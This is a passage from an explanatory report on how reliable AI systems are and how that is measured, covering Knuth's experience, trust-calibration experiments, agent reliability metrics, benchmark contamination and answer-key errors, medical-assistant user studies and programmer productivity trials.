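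The surprise concerned a problem Knuth had been working on for several weeks. In a grid of m × m × m points, each point has a one-way link to its neighbour in each of three directions, wrapping around at the edges. Knuth wanted a general way to divide the links into three closed routes that each visit every point exactly once. In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found a construction for odd values of m in about an hour, on its 31st attempt, and that Knuth then proved it correct. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

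By May 2026 Knuth had reported three more surprises on his website, all improvements that GPT-5.4 had found to one of his earlier notes. He had also scheduled a lecture called "Claude and *The Art of Computer Programming*" for 3 December. But AI had become a nuisance to him too, with volunteers now sending so many reports of possible errors in his books that he had to stop accepting them for a while.

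Knuth's case shows that a top expert can keep much the same opinion of AI for almost three years while the technology changes enormously. It can't show how common this is, because it is a single case and Knuth isn't a typical professional. It also doesn't show that he was wrong in 2023, when the system he tested did invent facts.

He also fits the hot stove effect only partly. He stopped testing, but he had enjoyed the experiment and gave lack of time as a reason. He eventually changed his mind because of a trial by his friend Filip Stappers, who put the problem to Claude, repeatedly reminded it to record its progress, and restarted it after errors. A person who has stopped using AI can still learn from colleagues who haven't, which limits how long a bad first impression can last in a well-connected profession.

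Knuth's revised verdict has some of the same weaknesses as his original one. His 20 questions tested general knowledge and wordplay in a chat window, while in 2026 a newer model worked on a long mathematical task and could run programs. One success shows that a model can solve a problem but gives little information about how often it fails. When Stappers asked Claude to continue with even values of m, it got stuck and eventually couldn't run its own programs properly. Other people soon solved that case with the help of GPT models. If Stappers had started with the even case, Knuth might have kept his old opinion for longer.

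### When verdicts move

People can correct a wrong impression of an AI quickly if they keep getting feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour was most numerous and how confident it was. Participants guessed whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer, repeating this 50 times. The AI was right 50% of the time overall. Because the colours were equally numerous, participants could do well only by working out how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

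| The AI's confidence | Correct guesses, first 10 trials | Correct guesses, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People coped well with an AI that was too confident or not confident enough. But when the AI's confidence was reversed, 44% never really learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

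Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple formula:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is a person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight they give its stated confidence. After each result, b and w change in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened.

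A typical participant began with b at about 0.6, meaning they expected the AI to be right 65% of the time when it said it was 50% confident. The researchers' estimates for the overconfident AI imply that one wrong answer at that confidence lowered the expectation to about 58%, while one right answer raised it only to 67%. With the underconfident AI, a wrong answer lowered it to about 62% and a right answer raised it to 69%. People reacted more strongly to whichever result was more informative about the AI they had, whereas algorithm aversion might suggest that they would always react more strongly to its mistakes.

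The experiment removed the conditions that make bad verdicts last. Participants couldn't quit after an early mistake, and they learned whether the AI was right even when they had guessed it was wrong. But if the tax lawyer rejects a chatbot's answer and does the work herself, she may never find out whether the answer was good. Even with feedback, a third of the people who worked with the human-like AI in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment still overused it after 60 rounds.

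A good experience with one chatbot may also do little to change what a person thinks of AI as a whole. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 220 participants in April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Some had a short conversation with one based on GPT-3.5 and the others didn't. Those who talked to it feared it less, enjoyed it more, and had a more critical and realistic view of its abilities. They were also less afraid of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but their fears about more abstract uses and their hopes for what AI could do for society didn't change.

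The study measured feelings more than estimates of reliability, and a short conversation is a weak test of whether general opinions can change. But if beliefs about reliability work the same way, a lawyer who decided in 2023 that AI can't do tax work could be pleasantly surprised by a new chatbot and treat it as an exception.

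## What do benchmarks show about reliability, and what do they miss?

Researchers can give a 2023 benchmark to a 2026 model, with the same questions and a known number of attempts, but a lawyer can't rerun an impression from 2023. Other people can also check a benchmark and the studies that use it. In τ-bench, an AI agent handles customer service requests, such as changing a flight booking. Cuadron and colleagues checked its 50 airline tasks and found errors in 24, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26 when they used the benchmark to study reliability. Readers of an early version of the Rabanser paper spotted a mistake in how it calculated consistency.

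### Why an average score isn't reliability

Systems A and B from the start of this reference had the same average score but very different patterns of failure. An average isn't enough for other reasons too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence that fits both.

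Their definition of failure is stricter than most marking schemes. They count a right answer as a failure if the system invented a premise to reach it, and they count it as a success when the system notices that it lacks the information to answer and passes the question to a person. A benchmark that only compares the final answer with a key would mark both cases the opposite way.

The conditions of use matter because people ask different questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of domestic tax questions correctly but only 50% of questions about foreign trusts. On a benchmark where one question in ten concerns foreign trusts, it scores 86%. For a lawyer who asks about foreign trusts half the time, it is right 70% of the time, so it gives her wrong answers more than twice as often as it does on the benchmark. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*,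 concludes that researchers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions.

Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to measure reliability. Unusually tricky questions are good for finding faults. Questions that resemble ordinary work may turn up fewer new faults, but they give better evidence of how often the system will fail in that work.

### Measuring the parts of reliability

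Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into scores from 0 to 1. They ran each task five times. Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and the overall consistency score is the average over all tasks.

An agent scores 1 on a task if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four or one succeed, and 0.04 if three or two succeed. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks and succeeds five, five, four and two times. Its success rate is 80%, and its consistency is (1 + 1 + 0.36 + 0.04)/4, or 0.60. System A, which also succeeds 80% of the time, would score 1. System B would score 0.36 over very many runs. With only five, it would average about 0.49 because a few runs often agree by luck, so the measure somewhat overstates the consistency of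 erratic agents.

The researchers also compared the steps an agent took and the time and money it used on each run. They measured the other dimensions as follows.

- **Robustness** is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The researchers reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as the names of data fields.
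- **Predictability** depends on how confident the agent says it is after finishing. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed.
- **Safety** is 1 minus the chance that the agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity of the breach. A minor breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1.

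Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and is right 80% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a lawyer decide which answers to check. She also needs discrimination, which means the agent is more confident on the tasks it got right than on those it got wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters, such as catastrophic harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. They treat safety as a separate requirement that good results elsewhere can't offset. Their separate safety score still has some of this problem, because one serious breach in 100 tasks gives 0.99, the same score as four minor ones.

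### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted the 26 airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, the test of web research and tool use.

Over those two years accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents coped well with failing tools and renamed fields, but many still had trouble when the request was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. The newest models also broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

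The slow rise in reliability should be interpreted carefully, because a model that fails a task every time gets a full score for consistency. If a model improves from never solving a task to solving it on half its tries, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Better models can therefore look less consistent because they have begun to solve harder tasks. This may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attributed to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. They deliberately kept the measure separate from capability, and it does show whether a result will repeat. But a lawyer would probably care more about the share of tasks an agent gets right every time, and that share can grow quickly while consistency stays the same.

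The results have other limits. Twenty-six tasks is a small test, the researchers ran each benchmark with only one set of surrounding software, and they relied on a language model to judge safety.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would need no separate work on reliability, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. But they say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep writing harder ones.

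### Ceilings and floors

*Humanity's First Exam*, Google's benchmark of easy prompts, tests whether agents are erratic only because their tasks are hard. In one example, a model sees a picture of a neon sign and has to list the colour of the third letter of each word.

Kelly and colleagues grouped the prompts into 136 families, each with four versions of a task. They scored the models by a lenient rule and a strict one. The lenient rule, which measures what they call the ceiling, gives a model credit if it succeeds within four attempts. The strict rule, which measures the floor, requires a model to get all four versions right across repeated attempts.

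| | Single try | Lenient rule (ceiling) | Strict rule (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best five models | 96% to 98% | 100% | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |
| Twelve models from three companies | not listed here | 98.5% to 100% | 18.6% to 92.4% |

The weakest of the twelve models dependably solved fewer than one in five families of easy tasks, while the strongest solved more than nine in ten. Their ceilings on these tasks were about the same, so the ceiling alone does not show this difference.

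The best models' failures seem to cluster. Even with only two attempts at each of the four versions, a model would need eight correct answers. If errors were independent, a model that was right 98% of the time would manage this 85% of the time, and one that was right 96% of the time would manage it 72% of the time. The best five did slightly better than 85%, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. That makes them a little like System A, although the lenient scores show that they could solve those families some of the time.

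Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would fail more than half of 23-step tasks if its errors were independent and it never caught one.

These scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd. In Zhao's terms, this method is good for finding faults but not for estimating a failure rate. It can also affect the ranking, since the five models came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a question that one of them failed is likely to be hard for closely related models. Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that no Google model came first.

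The lawyer's floor may well be higher if she works only with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the prompts include an image. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, most often misjudging a position, direction or path, or miscounting objects.

### Does the test measure what its makers say?

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024.

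| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the quality being tested | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| At least some questions drawn at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Error estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Where benchmarks did define the quality they were testing, nearly half of the definitions were contested. For example, people disagree about what "harmlessness" means, so two tests of it can give different results even if neither contains an error.

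The usual error bars assume random sampling, but many benchmarks use whatever questions were easy to get. The reviewers give the example of AIME, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score wouldn't predict how a model handles awkward ones.

A benchmark can also measure skills other than the one it is meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a fixed format, so a model that gives the right legal answer but misplaces a bracket may lose the mark. The score then understates the model's legal knowledge, although the formatting error would matter to a firm whose software needs that format.

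The review is stronger evidence of poor reporting than of poor tests, since a benchmark can measure the right thing even if its makers don't explain why. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences.

### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This overlap, which researchers call contamination, can let a model score well by reproducing answers from its training data.

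*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checks MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, for contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. Using a cautious rule, the study classed 13.8% of the questions as contaminated, and two thirds in the worst subject. When the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning, the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law. In a third experiment, models showed signs of having memorised 72.5% of the questions.

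The 7.0 points probably aren't all due to the questions the cautious rule caught. If a model would get 80% right without any help from memory, remembering the answer to every contaminated question would raise its score by only 13.8% of the remaining 20 points, or 2.8 points. Either many more questions had leaked, as the signs of memorisation suggest, or the rewording made some of them harder. The second explanation is quite plausible in law, where the answer often depends on the exact wording of the question.

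Contamination can happen without cheating. Bean, Kearns and colleagues point out that developers who spend years trying to improve on a popular benchmark end up with methods that suit it. The researchers consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid, but note that models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind.

Memorised answers could distort reliability scores as well as average scores. A model that has memorised an answer will probably repeat it on every run, so it would look more consistent than it is on new questions.

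### Wrong answer keys

The faults in the 24 airline tasks included wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, and predictability was also better. An agent that confidently does the right thing looks overconfident if it is graded against a wrong answer. Consistency didn't reliably change, which makes sense because an agent can give the same answer five times whether or not the key is correct.

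Answer keys for expert-level questions can also contain errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. A version of its 2025 paper cites an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. If so, a system with perfect knowledge would score only about 70% on those questions, and a much higher score would be a reason to suspect that the system had memorised the answer key.

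Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort the results most when a system rarely fails. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of questions and the key is wrong on another 3%. The measured failure rate is then about 5%, and most of the apparent failures are errors in the key. A benchmark can't show that a system fails less than 1% of the time unless its key is also wrong less than 1% of the time.

Some benchmark questions may have no correct answer. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) describes asking people to answer questions from several existing tests again, and reports serious concerns about some of the published labels. One example is whether an act is morally permissible, on which people may disagree.

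### When every system scores well

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, presents *Humanity's Last Exam* as a response to this problem, because models already scored above 90% on MMLU.

Tests that rely on people outscoring models can go out of date in the same way. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions. Its website said this average beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but its makers have since crossed out that claim.

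Saturation is a bigger problem for measuring capability than for measuring reliability. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the failure rate, even though it looks trivial on a ranking. But on a 200-question test, that rise is only two questions, which could easily be luck or two errors in the answer key. *Humanity's First Exam* partly avoids this problem by using a stricter rule that requires models to be right every time. Its best five models are within two points of each other on a single try, but almost 12 points apart under the stricter rule.

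### A model alone and a model with a user

All these tests leave out the person using the AI. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when that person is a member of the public.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, and agreed on what the person should do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK what they would do in two of the scenarios and which conditions they had in mind. They randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three AI models or whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

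| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People without an AI had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people with an AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged what to do next.

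The table shows that information got lost at two points. First, participants often left out important symptoms, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who mentioned severe stomach pains but not their exact location or frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. Second, when a model named a relevant condition, participants often failed to pick it out. Only 34.0% of the conditions that the models suggested were relevant, and only 38.7% of those on the participants' final lists were.

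A common reassurance about AI is that a person will check its work, and Rabanser and colleagues describe this review as a backstop that makes an imperfect assistant acceptable. These participants weren't much of a backstop, because they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. A tax lawyer reading a draft on tax is much better able to judge it.

Existing tests didn't predict how well people would do with the models. The models usually got a passing score on 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, but their scores had little relation to their users' results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they had difficulty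 with different scenarios than people did.

The gap in identifying conditions between the models alone (94.9% on average) and people using them (under 34.5%) probably exaggerates what users lose. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favors long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller on the question of what to do next, which had a single correct answer. The models alone scored 56.3% on it, and people using them scored under 44.2%. The models also date from 2024, and nobody in the study was actually ill.

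Trials with medical staff have had less striking results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises research in which doctors with AI often outperformed doctors without it, but didn't necessarily outperform the AI alone. In 2025, a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya gave an AI assistant to half of 103 clinical officers, who together saw 9,691 patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

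### Can better benchmarks fix these problems?

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that these are faults of particular tests. Researchers found the bad airline tasks and removed them. *Humanity's First Exam* repeats its questions, varies them and keeps 432 of its 544 prompts private, and a public contest is collecting new ones. Bean, Kearns and colleagues criticize benchmarks, but they offer a checklist for building better ones and don't suggest giving them up.

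This reply is largely right about contamination, wrong answer keys and saturation, but the repairs have drawbacks. Keeping questions private protects them from leaking, but it also stops outsiders from checking the key, which is how the airline errors were found. Rabanser and colleagues want benchmarks that generate fresh tasks by changing details such as field names and tool failures. That would make memorising harder, but Qiu's results with mathematics templates showed that ten variations on one problem can provide little more evidence than a single problem.

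Researchers are also trying to include the user in their tests. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice, which is relevant to the missing symptoms in the Oxford study. It cites a classic study of outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models questioned a simulated patient in 60 difficult cases and averaged 27% correct diagnoses, compared with 48% for junior doctors using the same interface.

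*MedRoundsQA* recommends tests with simulated patients as a cheap step before studies with real people. They seem a reasonable way to reject bad systems, since a model that can't get the facts from a simulated patient is unlikely to get them from a real patient who is frightened. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because simulated patients were poor predictors of how real ones behaved in the Oxford study.

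Matching a benchmark to a particular user's work is harder, because even a flawless public tax benchmark would have a different mix of questions from the user's own. Tests with real users come closer to actual use but are slow. The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the three they tested.

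## Do spot-checks overstate or understate reliability?

Spot-checks can overstate or understate reliability, depending mostly on how hard the tester's questions are compared with real work and how many wrong answers the tester accepts as right. A verdict can also be inaccurate because the tester tried an old version or was lucky or unlucky.

For any task, let p be the chance that the AI succeeds, and m the share of its errors that the tester fails to notice. The tester counts a success whenever the AI is right, and also when it is wrong and she doesn't notice. On average, the success rate she sees is therefore the mean, over the tasks she chose, of

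p + (1 − p)m

The true success rate is the mean of p over her real work. If she tests a fair sample of that work and catches every error, her spot-checks will give the same rate on average.

### Two testers and one chatbot

Suppose a chatbot succeeds on 95% of ordinary tax questions and 60% of hard ones, and one question in 20 at a tax practice is hard. Its true success rate there is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 93%.

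An expert at the practice wants to know where the chatbot fails, so half of her trials are trick questions, which are as difficult for it as the hard questions. She catches every error and, on average, sees it fail in 22% of her trials. She concludes that it fails on 22% of questions, more than three times the true rate of about 7%.

Her colleague tries only ordinary questions and misses half the errors, so he sees a success rate of 95% + 0.5 × 5%, or 97.5%. He therefore puts the failure rate at 2.5%, little more than a third of the true rate. His success rate is only four points off and hers is 16, but their estimates of the failure rate are wrong by similar factors.

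The table shows what other testers would see on average.

| Share of hard questions in the test | Catches every error | Misses half | Misses two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| 5% (as in real work) | 93.3% | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| 25% | 86.3% | 93.1% | 95.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 88.8% | 92.5% |

Some of these testers estimate reliability almost correctly by accident. One who asks 50% trick questions and misses two thirds of the errors gets an estimate of 92.5%, because her two mistakes almost cancel out. The same method would give her a badly wrong estimate for the next chatbot if its errors were easier to spot.

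In practice m probably varies between tasks, and errors on hard questions are likely the easiest to miss. If the expert caught every error on ordinary questions but only half of those on trick questions, she would see 87.5% and still underrate the chatbot, but by less.

### Which questions people choose

Nobody seems to have measured how hard testers' questions are compared with the rest of their work. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, most people said they test with tasks from their own work, which suggests the tests are fairly representative, but almost half sometimes make their instructions vague on purpose. Even real tasks can be a poor sample, because a lawyer trying to remember a test case is more likely to think of the trust dispute that took a month than of the 40 routine returns she filed in the same month.

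Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, also gives a theoretical argument that an AI will look less reliable on a fair sample of someone's work than on a benchmark. The model assumes that an AI has the right answers at scattered points in a space of tasks and guesses in between, with larger errors in wider gaps. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres and eight. The average span is five metres, but 80% of a walk across the bridge is on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. When the known points fall at random, the gap around a randomly chosen task is, on average, twice as wide as the average gap.

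If Gans is right, a user who meets more failures than the benchmark predicts has an accurate impression, and the benchmark overstates reliability. But the argument assumes that the benchmark gives every gap the same weight and that users' tasks are spread evenly. Training data is probably densest on the subjects people ask about most, because people also write most about them, and this would shrink the effect or even reverse it. Gans offers a model but no measurements of real users.

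### How many errors get past an expert?

Researchers have measured m more directly, usually by planting errors in an AI's output. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

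In this experiment, 78% of the drafts were sound, but a physician who missed two thirds of the errors would have judged 93% sound. The researchers counted an error as missed if the physician didn't edit it, even if the physician had noticed it.

People can become less alert when an AI's first answers are correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

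| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first ten mammograms worked like a spot-check in which the AI made no mistakes. Ten correct results can't rule out a failure rate of 26%, and the AI was wrong on 30% of the mammograms that followed. Long experience helped radiologists a great deal, but even the most experienced misread more than half of the cases the AI got wrong. The chest X-ray study mentioned earlier found no such effect from bad advice, so the size of the problem depends on the setting.

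Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice didn't. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

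All these doctors were trying to treat patients or read scans, whereas someone testing an AI is looking for mistakes and should find more of them. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In that study, 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores in front of them. The researchers had shifted some of those scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the raters that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that any had been changed. The raters then recorded how much they agreed with each score. When one of the 26 planted errors was compared with a sound score, both chosen at random, the raters agreed less with the planted error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So they could tell wrong scores from right ones to some extent, but not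 dependably. The quality of a teaching video is partly a matter of taste, though, which makes a wrong score harder to recognise than a wrong dose or tax rate.

People judge AI output much better when they can easily compare it with something they know. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about one in eight remained. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to think of what is missing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often.

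The tax lawyer would probably catch a wrong rate at once, but she might well miss a relief that the chatbot's answer left out, particularly if she had forgotten it herself.

### Right answers marked wrong

Testers also make the opposite mistake. If a is the share of right answers that a tester marks as wrong, the success rate she sees on average becomes the mean of

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)m

When an AI is usually right, the share of right answers an expert rejects (a) matters more than the share of errors she misses (m), because there are more right answers to misjudge. Suppose a tax lawyer tries the chatbot that is right 93% of the time on a fair sample of her work, misses half of its errors and rejects 10% of its right answers. The missed errors add 3.5 points to the success rate she sees, but the rejected right answers take off 9.3. She sees a success rate of about 87%, so she underrates the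 chatbot. To overrate it, she would have to reject fewer than about 4% of its right answers.

The radiologists had this problem as well. When the suggestion was right, even the very experienced ones gave a different rating about 18% of the time. Some of this may reflect ordinary disagreement about borderline mammograms, but lawyers disagree in a similar way when they would rewrite a colleague's good drafting.

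Experience with AI seems to reduce one mistake and increase the other. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at how often people switched to an AI's suggestion after giving their own answer.

| | Had used AI before | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was wrong | 32.3% | 40.2% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 47.1% | 51.0% |

Experienced users rejected more bad advice than other users, but they also rejected more good advice. The difference was larger for bad advice, so they may have been slightly better at telling the two apart, but most of it looks like general scepticism. A sceptic's spot-check will tend to understate reliability because sceptics also reject some good answers.

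### Rare failures

Chance doesn't bias spot-checks in either direction on average, but most people who ask only a few questions overestimate reliability. If many people each ask the 93% chatbot five typical questions and judge the answers perfectly, about 71% of them will see no failures, and the rest will see a failure rate of at least 20%.

A well-known psychology experiment suggests that people act on such samples as if they were complete. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students a series of choices between gambles (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*). In one, they could choose three points for certain or an 80% chance of four points. Half the students read the odds. The others saw only two unlabelled buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to see how many points each gave before choosing one for real.

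Among the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who learned by pressing buttons. The button-pressers behaved as though the one-in-five chance of getting nothing hardly mattered, whereas people who read about a small risk usually give it too much weight.

Hertwig and colleagues found two causes. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds would predict. The students also gave more weight to what they saw last. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes seen. Other researchers objected that small samples alone could explain the result, but in later experiments the effect persisted even when people saw the rare event as often as its true odds would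 predict.

If an AI fails badly once in 200 tasks, a tester who runs ten trials has a 95% chance of seeing no such failure. A tester who sees none will probably act as if it never happens. The suspicious expert may overestimate how often the chatbot makes ordinary mistakes and still underestimate the risk of a disastrous one, unless her trick questions happen to trigger it.

Experiencing a failure may also make it seem less serious. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked people to assess kinds of failure by AI agents. Of 365 assessments, 187 concerned failures the person had experienced. People rated these as less severe than failures they considered plausible but hadn't experienced, and they were more willing to delegate such work again. The study connects this to the same gap between description and experience. But the failures users remember may have been mild, and people whose agents failed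 badly may have stopped using them.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

The best-known measurement of professionals' beliefs about AI concerns speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial they ran for METR. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI for it. They completed 246 tasks, which averaged about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

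| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more (range 2% to 39% more) |

For a task that would take an hour without AI, the programmers believed afterwards that it had taken 48 minutes with AI, but it took about 71. The measured times came mainly from the programmers' own records, so their overall impression contradicted what they had written down task by task. Their forecasts matched which tasks took longer reasonably well, with correlations of about 0.6, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general.

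Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The same AI tools might have saved time on a small new project.

The tools have also improved. In a February update on a second trial, METR (2026) reported results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, but METR believes both results probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting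 tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

That is unusually direct evidence of how much the choice of tasks matters. The random assignment was sound, but the programmers had already removed many of the tasks on which AI would have looked best. A spot-check has no random assignment, and the tester chooses everything.

Surveys still produce much larger figures than the trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They reported that it increased the value of their work by less, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. METR could check the public work of two of the seven people who gave the most extreme answers, and is confident that both exaggerated. But the trials and the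 survey covered different people doing different work, so the gap between their results doesn't measure exaggeration.

### Easy tasks that AI makes slower

Members of the public also expect too much of AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,691 participants in total, using 24 short tasks such as naming Olympic medallists. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, either alone or with a chatbot.

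| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

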